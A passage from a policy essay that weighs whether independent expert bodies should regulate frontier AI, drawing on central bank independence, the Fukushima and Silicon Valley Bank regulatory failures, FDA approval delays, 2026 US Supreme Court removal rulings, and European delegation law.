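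The benefits of central bank independence seem to arrive slowly. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) use data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 to estimate its effect. Moving from the least independent quarter of central banks to the most independent eventually lowers annual inflation by an estimated 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, find that the full effect on money supply growth takes about ten years. People apparently need time to believe that a new law will last.

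Garriga and Rodriguez, and separately Jung and colleagues, try to answer objections like Posen's by looking at reforms in neighbouring countries. Reforms tend to spread within a region, so if a country reforms because its neighbours did, the reform probably owes less to its own preference for low inflation. This helps, but neighbours may also copy each other's budgets and exchange-rate policies, or take the same advice from the International Monetary Fund, which could also lower inflation. The evidence that independence lowers inflation is good by the standards of research on political institutions, but much weaker than evidence from an experiment.

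Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that the effect of central bank independence on inflation depends on how constrained politicians already are. Where constraints were strong, inflation was already low and independence changed little. Where they were very weak, rulers could ignore the new law, as in Zimbabwe after 1995. Inflation fell clearly after reform mainly in countries between these extremes. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove independence caused the fall, since governments often introduced it together with other measures against inflation.

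Politicians who lose one way of rewarding their supporters may make more use of another, a "seesaw effect". After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. Similarly, a president who could no longer get a favoured company's AI model through a safety review might give the company cheap land for data centres instead.

### Pressure on banks that are independent by law

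In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, Binder (2024) searched country reports by two business information firms for signs of political pressure on 118 central banks. About 39 per cent of the banks faced pressure at least once between 2010 and 2019, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Turkey's central bank scores about 0.9 for legal independence, among the highest in the world, but it was under pressure in 60 per cent of the quarters she studied.

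Across all the countries, Binder found almost no relationship between legal independence and how often politicians applied pressure. Legal independence can still matter, because a minister who can give orders has no need to apply pressure, and a strong statute may help a governor resist it. But Binder also found that inflation tends to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank reportedly resists. She suggests this happens because people who think the bank might give in expect higher prices.

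The clearest case of a legally independent expert giving in to political pressure is probably Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, from 1970. President Richard Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. He could not legally order them, but he had appointed Burns, was his friend, and pressed him repeatedly in person, by telephone and in writing. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had six.

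Presidents also talk to the Fed for innocent reasons, such as a recession, so the number of meetings doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel uses a statistical model that tracks contacts, interest rates, prices and output together. He looks for unexpected changes in which contacts and prices rise while interest rates fall, and he requires that such a change be the main cause of the surge in meetings in late 1971.

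Drechsel estimates that pressure equal to ten extra contacts in a quarter eventually raises prices by about 4 per cent. Nixon and Burns met 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Half that pressure over six months would mean 17 extra contacts, which by his estimate would raise prices by about 7 per cent after a decade. He finds little sign that pressure produces the higher output the president wants.

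The method assumes that pressure raises prices, so it can't test the direction of the initial effect. It uses the data to estimate how large the effect is, how long it lasts and what happens to output. Drechsel gets similar results when he also uses Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

Voting records are part of the evidence that Burns gave in to Nixon. Before Nixon's re-election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. An AI regulator could publish its members' votes for the same reason. If the chair approved a model against the advice of most of the technical staff, outsiders would at least have grounds to ask why.

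Independent central banks also make mistakes without political pressure. In 2021 the Fed called rising inflation "transitory", and inflation then reached its highest level in four decades. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, blame groupthink and a lack of consequences. They point out that Fed officials have faced pressure to resign over their personal trading but not over ruinous policy errors.

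Their remedy would let the president dismiss members of the Fed's board at will, while giving more votes to the regional banks and letting state governors choose those banks' directors. President Trump appointed Miran to the board in 2025. The complaint about accountability is fair, but Drechsel's results suggest that the remedy is risky. Nixon got his way without being able to dismiss Burns at will, and a president with that power would have found it easier to pressure him.

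### The nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

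The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions to act.

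A separate Nuclear Safety Commission, whose members were mostly academic specialists, was supposed to check the agency's work. In the 1990s it had told plant operators that they didn't need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and had then asked them to write the justification for this decision.

The regulators also failed to use knowledge from abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required its nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, including its power supply. The Japanese agency learned of these measures but did not tell the operators about them. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

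The capture was unusually thorough, but the safety agency had very little independence to abuse, and the commission found that its staff knew less than the companies they regulated. Officials often came from other parts of the ministry and moved on after a few years. Japan concluded that its nuclear regulator needed more expertise and more independence. In 2012 it replaced the agency with an authority outside the ministry and restricted the new authority's staff from moving back to departments that promote nuclear power.

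The academics' conduct is more awkward for supporters of expert rule. They had credentials and a formally separate body, yet they let the industry write the reasons for a decision that suited it. A panel of distinguished computer scientists could do the same if it had no testing staff of its own and had to rely on developers to explain why a danger was too unlikely to test for. Putting an AI regulator inside a department that also promotes AI exports would repeat the safety agency's problem.

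### Bank supervisors before the failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they became worried. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Fed was the bank's main federal supervisor. Seven weeks after the closure, it published a review of its own work, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

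The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also harshly criticized the supervisors. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become. It had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when the bank failed.

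Ignorance was only part of the problem, because the supervisors also did too little to make the bank act on their warnings. It had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Its managers had also changed the assumptions in their risk model so that the danger looked smaller, and AI developers could do much the same with a safety test.

Barr attributed the hesitation partly to politics. A 2018 law had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, and the review said the Fed then went further than the law required. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision at the time, rejected this account. Barr was appointed by a Democratic president and Quarles by a Republican, and an agency reviewing its own failure has reason to blame its previous leaders.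 But the 31 warnings were issued whichever account is right.

Katz and Miran add that the banks took interest-rate risks partly because the Fed had signalled that rates would stay low. An institution with two jobs may find it hard to warn people that it could be wrong about one of them. They also argue that bank supervision, unlike setting interest rates, is political by nature and belongs under presidential appointees. If they are right, the success of independent monetary policy is a poor guide to supervising AI developers, because that work is closer to the Fed's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

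### Approving too little

Regulators can also do harm by refusing or delaying approval. People harmed by a dangerous medicine that a drug agency approved can be identified and can hire lawyers, but those who die because the agency delayed a good one usually never learn that it could have saved them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too often, whereas a politician facing an election has the opposite incentive.

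The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owes much of its reputation to its reviewer Frances Kelsey, who in 1960 refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs were effective, not just safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after that, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, and that some of the drugs that never reached the American market would have been useless.

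Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe took about 56,000 years of life. On those figures, the FDA had been too slow, and quicker decisions were worth the extra risk.

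But also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If Carpenter is right, Hassabis's proposed 30-day testing period for frontier models could lead to a rush of doubtful approvals as the deadline nears.

The right amount of caution also varies from case to case. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strong the evidence for a drug should be if the aim is to minimise total harm to patients. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that about 25 per cent would be better. For some less deadly diseases, the usual standard was too lax. One fixed level of caution for every AI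 model would probably also be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

Supporters of nuclear power make a similar complaint about the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval, and it waited about six years for final certification. Delays can cause deaths if coal plants run in the meantime. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

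It is less clear how much of the industry's decline is the regulator's fault. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of reactor containment buildings in the United States more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. NuScale's first planned power plant was cancelled in 2023, after the regulator had certified its design, because its electricity had become too expensive. Two new reactors in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but took more than a decade to finish, largely because of construction problems.

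Elected politicians can correct an over-cautious agency without taking over its decisions. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI statute could include a similar instruction from the start, and require the regulator to publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal.

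### Is AI enough like monetary policy?

Central banks have the best record of the agencies described here, so the case for giving appointed experts power over AI depends a lot on whether governing AI resembles setting monetary policy. Five features of monetary policy help explain why independence has worked fairly well there.

| Feature | Monetary policy | Decisions about frontier AI | Does AI match? |
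|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed, measurable goal | Low inflation, often with a target of 2 per cent | Possible for a few narrow dangers | Partly |
| Quick feedback | Monthly price figures | Quick for common misuse, slow or absent for rare disasters | Partly |
| Reversible errors | The bank can change interest rates at its next meeting | A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not published weights | Partly |
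| A settled body of knowledge | Decades of data and standard models | No agreed way to assess frontier models | No |
| A weak lobby against it | Many lenders and investors want low inflation | Rich developers lose money from a refusal | No |

Unlike "safe AI", a limit on how much a model may help untrained people make a pathogen is a measurable goal. Even monetary policy is more complicated than it appears in the table, because Congress tells the Fed to pursue high employment as well as stable prices.

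Feedback would be reasonably quick for software attacks, since a developer or a hospital may notice within weeks that criminals are using a model. It would not be quick for engineered pathogens. Central banks also get feedback when somebody attacks their independence. According to the Bundesbank speech, President Trump's pressure on the Fed since 2025 has pushed down share prices and weakened the dollar. If a president pressured an AI regulator, the share prices of AI companies would probably rise.

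Errors in monetary policy are only partly reversible. The Fed could raise interest rates in 2022, but prices that had already gone up did not come back down. Still, the Fed has many chances to learn, because its rate-setting committee meets eight times a year and a single bad decision rarely does lasting damage. Decisions about AI could cause irreversible harm, which is a reason to want competent people making them, but it also means those people can't become competent through repeated trial and error, as central bankers did.

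An AI regulator's lack of a lobby may matter most. If Posen is right, central bank independence lasts where a powerful group shares the bank's goals. Frontier developers have proposed regulators for themselves, but they would lose money whenever a regulator blocked a release. Regulated companies can also push for weaker rules, as Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive did before Congress relaxed them for banks of its size in 2018. An AI regulator would need allies with money of their own, such as insurers, banks and hospital groups that would have to pay for a large cyberattack. It also could not count on the special protection that the Supreme Court has given the Fed.

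People who think the comparison holds can reasonably reply that several of these features came after independence. Germany's central bank had been independent for 20 years when Kydland and Prescott published the theory that economists now use to justify central bank independence. New Zealand's central bank was the first to adopt an explicit inflation target, and it did so only around 1990. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. When Congress demanded proof that drugs work, many companies had never run a proper controlled trial, and the FDA's demands helped make such trials standard. An AI regulator with the power to refuse a release could likewise force developers to pay for better tests, which nobody has much reason to do while testing is voluntary.

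That reply is convincing about knowledge and goals but less so about errors, because central banks and drug agencies learned from mistakes that their countries survived. A new AI regulator could learn in the same way from mistakes about models that developers host themselves and can withdraw within hours. It would have to be much more careful about published weights and models' help with pathogens, where its first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

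## What constitutions and statutes allow

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, whenever he likes. In a separate decision, it kept a Federal Reserve governor in office after the president had tried to fire her. The Fed's protection from such dismissals is now much rarer among agencies. Congress can still create a commission of AI experts with power over developers, but it almost certainly can't stop a president from firing them when they block a model he wants released.

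### Why the president may fire the experts

Before the ruling, the obvious model for an AI regulator was a commission like the FTC. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five members, no more than three from one party, who serve staggered seven-year terms. ControlAI's proposed regulator would also have staggered terms and a limit on members from one party. The president could remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats without alleging any misconduct, telling them that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

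In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of the Supreme Court's nine justices that the law protecting Slaughter from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president, and makes him responsible for faithfully executing the laws. He can't do this alone, so he needs subordinates, and Roberts argued that a president can't answer to voters for subordinates he can't dismiss. Roberts also relied on a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of the new departments, and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster whom President Wilson had fired.

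The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same law. The justices thought then that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and merely assisted Congress and the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* recounts how judges at first applied that decision broadly and later narrowed it. Roberts's majority overruled what was left.

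Roberts pointed out that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges their cases itself and sues for penalties. An AI regulator with a veto would use similar powers to decide which tests a model must pass, order a developer to withhold a model that failed, and sue if the developer released it anyway.

He also denied that independence puts experts in charge. Freeing officials from the president "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance", he wrote, and often makes them more obedient to Congress. When one elected person controls the regulators, voters know whom to blame. But Maskin and Tirole's model suggests that this accountability works only if voters learn in time whether a decision was right.

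Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion recounts how, early in the twentieth century, Woodrow Wilson and the legal scholar James Landis wanted technical experts, shielded from voters, to make rules, enforce them and judge disputes under them. The FTC soon departed from this model. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to lumber interests that the commission had investigated, and Gorsuch thinks he owed his post mainly to party loyalty. Franklin Roosevelt fired him because he was too conservative for the New Deal. His appointment shows that job security doesn't make anyone an expert, but that supports strict qualifications as much as easy dismissal, and nothing in the ruling stops Congress from setting qualifications for an AI commission.

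Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves the terms of dismissal to Congress and the president. They had agreed on removal protection since 1887, when Congress set up a commission to regulate the railways, and more than a dozen later presidents had accepted similar laws. She also explained that other safeguards depend on removal protection, because without it a president can get around a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. She expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for an AI regulator, to be among the agencies that lose their independence.

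Sotomayor conceded that presidents already had plenty of influence. They usually name the chair and can use an agency's budget to put pressure on it, and the FTC's priorities shifted with each change of president even while its members had protection. So the ruling may change less in ordinary years than it seems to. Protection matters most when a president badly wants a particular decision, and an AI regulator would face that situation whenever a leading model failed its tests.

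### What protection is left

A body might need protection from budget pressure and from instruction, as well as from dismissal. Congress can still shield a regulator's budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve rather than through annual votes in Congress. Protection from instruction is weaker, because a 2025 executive order requires many formerly independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review.

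The job security of expert staff is uncertain. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not address lower-ranking officers or the civil service. The Wharton professors' design, in which the president can remove the heads of the supervisor but examiners keep their jobs, therefore looks lawful for now. But Gorsuch observed that presidents can reclassify posts as policy-making, which removes the usual protections, and that the administration had recently done this to tens of thousands of posts. The post of an examiner who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release could easily be reclassified in the same way.

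A badly drafted law could increase the president's power. When judges find a clause protecting officials from removal unconstitutional, they usually strike out only that clause and leave the agency's powers in place. Gorsuch worried that if this happened across the government, a company that survived one agency's investigation could then face a hostile rule from another, with the same president controlling both. If Congress created a powerful AI commission and the courts then removed its members' protection, the president would gain a veto over every frontier developer. Congress could guard against this by providing that the commission loses its veto if its members lose their protection, but then no one would have a veto.

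### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and four other Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

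The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". Roberts read this to mean that the reason must show she is unfit for the post, and not be an excuse to replace her with someone more agreeable. She must also get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements. The justices didn't decide whether the allegations were true, and Trump may try to remove her again after a fair procedure.

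The Supreme Court also ruled that the Fed governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) confirms. Roberts based this ruling on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. Congress realised that it would have to "tie its own hands", which is the argument about promises that Kydland and Prescott published two centuries later. It chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, then set up two more national banks on similar lines in 1791 and 1816. Roberts regards the Fed as their successor.

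Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, dissented in this case. The government had never challenged the Fed's protection, so neither side had submitted arguments on it, yet the Court settled the question in a few paragraphs. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Kavanaugh's main additional reason was that doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies.

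### Could an AI body claim the same exception?

Lawyers for an independent AI commission would have some basis for arguing that it should be an exception, as the Fed is. Roberts accepted that the Fed is far more powerful than the early banks and said that a tradition need not stay "trapped in amber". If the principle is that some promises are safe only when politicians can't break them, a promise to block dangerous models seems to fit it well. Barrett asked whether history might allow exceptions besides the Fed and noted that the majority did not answer.

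Justice Elena Kagan had supplied another argument a year earlier, when the Court first hinted that it would treat the Fed separately. She wrote that the Fed's independence rests on the "same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). If she is right, there is no principled reason to protect the people who set interest rates from being fired but not the people who test AI models.

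The counterargument is simpler and probably stronger. Roberts drew from the early banks the principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, and he did not mention promises in general. No independent body approved new technologies in 1791. Congress can't easily get around this by giving the job to the Fed, because the Supreme Court warned in a footnote to *Cook* that its ruling might not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

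Kagan's argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Justice Clarence Thomas sees no constitutional basis for the Fed's independence and concludes that the president should be able to fire its governors too.

An independent AI commission would also probably lack the votes it needs on the current Court. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* would presumably uphold its independence, but they would need two more justices. The most likely two are Roberts and Kavanaugh, who protected the Fed because of a history that no AI body has. A future Court could decide otherwise, but a legislature that wants a working regulator this decade shouldn't design one that depends on that happening.

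### Limits on what a regulator may decide

A commission whose members the president can dismiss would still be lawful, but other rules would limit its decisions. Under the nondelegation doctrine, only Congress may make laws, so it can't tell an agency to do whatever seems best. Courts have applied this limit leniently. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld a system in which the Federal Communications Commission decides how much telephone companies must pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no rate or cap, but the majority held that it had given enough guidance by saying what the money was for and requiring a sufficient amount.

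A law against releasing models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm would probably pass the same test, especially if it defined the catastrophes. Gorsuch would prefer a stricter test. In his *Slaughter* opinion he argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers because it thought they would be independent. The president now controls those powers and can veto any bill to take them back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Gorsuch would let experts advise Congress and fill in details, but only Congress could make the rules that bind private conduct.

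If a majority came to agree with him, the rule against models that more than double untrained people's success at making a pathogen would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a rule against models that pose a "significant risk", because Congress itself would have set the limit.

A related rule, the major questions doctrine, requires an agency that claims an extraordinary power to point to clear words in a statute. A commission with a general duty to keep AI safe could not use that duty to justify halting all frontier training. Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. This requirement fits Tucker's view that elected legislators should make such choices.

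The Supreme Court also ended a 40-year-old rule in *Loper Bright* (2024) that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Suppose a law covers models that give "material assistance" to an attacker, and the regulator applies it to a model that only summarises published research. A judge would now decide for herself whether a summary counts. She would still defer to the regulator on matters of fact, such as how many volunteers completed a laboratory step. Congress can also authorise the regulator to define a term.

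*Loper Bright* can also protect experts, because a judge who won't defer to an agency's reading of the law may not defer to a president's either. Roberts quoted the decision in *Cook* when he rejected the government's claim that the president alone decides what counts as cause for dismissal.

Private bodies face a further restriction. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission approved them. The Court followed the same logic in *Consumers' Research*, where a private company estimated the funding the telephone subsidies would need but a government agency made the decision.

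Whether a private body may write binding rules can depend on how much control a government agency has over them. Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change them, and another appeals court then upheld the law. Judges later disagreed about whether the authority could also enforce its rules.

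### A private board under a government supervisor

Hassabis's proposed standards body would have to satisfy the same rule. Mark Thomas gives the most detailed plan for such a body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He observes that the president now controls any government supervisor, so he would rely on a private non-profit board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms longer than the four-year presidential term.

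Membership would be compulsory for developers with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The developers would elect some of the governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Mark Thomas wants independent governors with judgement and political sense, closer to activist investors than to eminent academics, because the staff would design the tests and the governors would approve rules and settle disputes.

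A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. The supervisor could veto candidates who won both majorities but could not choose them. The double majority is meant to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also gives the industry a veto over the people who oversee it. On a board with five industry governors and seven independent ones, for example, three industry governors could block any candidate known for strictness.

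A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the board. The companies would pass the charge on to their customers, which would spread the cost across the whole AI economy and make the board less dependent on any one developer. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, so that neither a hostile government nor an ambitious board could move it very far. The board could then pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress does not allow for civil servants.

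Thomas would create the supervisor by building on an existing testing centre in the Commerce Department. Every rule would need its approval. It could also require the board to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the board failed to produce one. A developer that disputed a decision could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

These powers satisfy the limits on private bodies, but they also give the president indirect influence over the board. He couldn't fire the board, but he could fire the head of the supervisor, who could refuse the board's rules, reject its budget, veto its new members and overturn its decision on a particular model. The board could say that a model is dangerous, but it wouldn't have the final say on whether the model stays off the market. The arrangement would still offer some protection, because a president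 who wanted an exception for a favoured company would have to get it through a formal appeal that a court could review, rather than through an informal request.

Two legal risks remain. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated a board that oversees company auditors as part of the government, even though Congress had called it a private corporation, because the government had created it and appointed its members. Mark Thomas's board would fill its own seats, which helps its claim to be private, but a statute might name its first independent members, and opponents would point to that. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government had reviewed the decision. A private body's refusal that ruined a product launch could face the same objection, so the supervisor would have to review refusals very quickly.

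### Judges, advisers and states

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 relies on the courts instead. Registered evaluators would report to the Commerce Department, and a federal judge would make the decision. Judges have the protection that *Slaughter* denies to commissioners, because they serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment. They aren't AI experts, but they are used to deciding between experts who disagree. Congress would have to specify how much danger is too much, since a judge needs a legal standard to apply.

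The weak point of such a system is how a case reaches the independent judge. The Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that deciding whether to sue on the government's behalf is a core executive power. If only the Commerce Department can bring a case, a president can protect a developer by telling the department not to file one. Evaluators could make that embarrassing by publishing their findings, if the law lets them, but the judge still couldn't act until someone brought a case.

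Giving experts an advisory role is legally much easier than giving them governing power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work, and he did not rule out bodies that investigate and inform without enforcing anything. Congress could therefore create a permanent laboratory that tests frontier models and reports to legislators, and could probably keep the president from dismissing its scientists. The laboratory would resemble the evaluators that Maskin and Tirole recommend. Congress would have to be careful about how the laboratory got its models, because ordering a developer to hand one over might count as enforcing the law.

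*Slaughter* is also about the federal president, not state governors. California's constitution already protects the commissioners who regulate its electricity and telephone companies. The governor appoints them, but only the state legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. California could create an AI commission along the same lines, and few frontier developers could afford to give up the state's market. But Congress can override state law, and a developer that had failed California's tests would have a strong reason to ask it to.

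### The European rule

European law has almost the opposite problem. In 1958 the European Court of Justice heard a complaint from Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, about a scheme to subsidise scrap metal. The authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market had left two private bodies to run it. The judges ruled that the authority could hand over clearly defined tasks if it could check the results against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because then the private bodies would be making policy in its place.

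This Meroni doctrine now limits what EU institutions can delegate to EU agencies, though judges have relaxed it somewhat. In 2014 the court ruled that the EU's securities regulator could, in emergencies, ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The British government had objected that this gave the regulator too much discretion. The court disagreed because the law listed the conditions for a ban and required the regulator to consult other bodies first.

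An EU agency of AI experts could probably apply the pathogen rule, because that only requires judging a factual question against a fixed limit, but it probably could not decide whether AI development as a whole should slow down. The doctrine doesn't restrict the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the largest models, because the office is part of the European Commission and not a separate agency. For the same reason, the commissioners, who are mostly former politicians, make the final decisions.

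European judges have sometimes required protections against dismissal that American judges forbid. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early when it reorganised the authority. The EU could require the same independence of national AI regulators. The European Central Bank's independence is even better protected because it is written into the EU's treaties, which can be changed only if every member state agrees.

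### Keeping experts within their mandate

Administrative law already restrains unelected officials. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a draft of any new rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored relevant evidence or can't explain how the evidence led to the decision. An AI regulator would have to publish its tests before using them and tell a developer why its model had failed.

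A case from 1980 shows how a court might deal with the words "significant risk". The workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. The lead opinion said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol fumes might be.

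The two differ by a factor of a million, and experts would have to decide where between them to draw the line. Judges usually defer to their judgment. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This is sensible because judges know less than the agency does, but it means that courts check an expert's reasoning much better than her numbers.

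The duty to give reasons also applies to the president's appointees, so it partly makes up for the lost protection from dismissal. After Ronald Reagan took office, the road safety agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 1983 because the agency had barely considered requiring airbags alone. A president can fire an AI regulator who blocks a model, but a replacement who allowed it would still have to explain why the test results no longer mattered. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court repeated a statement from an earlier case that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens about the reasons officials give.

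This kind of control works unevenly, however. A developer whose model the regulator blocks has a clear injury and can afford lawyers, so it can nearly always sue. People who might be harmed by a model the regulator approves usually can't, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which they may not have until the harm has happened. A regulator that wants to stay out of court will therefore be tempted to approve models. Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring detailed written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by authorising state governments to challenge approvals, although a state would still have to convince a judge that it stood to suffer harm.

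## How elected politicians have handled AI

Presidents and Congress would keep so much control over an American AI regulator that how elected politicians handle decisions about AI matters a lot. Critics of elected government expect politicians to neglect dangers that voters can't see. The evidence from AI covers only a few years, but researchers have tested the same prediction over a longer period by studying natural disasters.

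### Relief, preparedness and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in almost every American county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for the national result each year, so a county's lasting loyalty to one party can't explain their results.

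Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain in votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

But preparedness was a very good investment. Later damage was lower where the government had spent more on preparedness over the previous two terms. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year term and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of defenses such as flood barriers. The standard error for the first figure implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. Both figures are averages, and the next project might return less if the government had already picked the best ones. Even so, the government spent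 about $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

Testing a frontier model before its release is preparedness in this sense, so the study seems to give reason to doubt that politicians will do it well. Healy and Malhotra's own checks gave little support to the obvious explanation, that voters are short-sighted. They found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. Stopping a dangerous model also protects people without paying any of them, so a politician who does it may win no votes for it.

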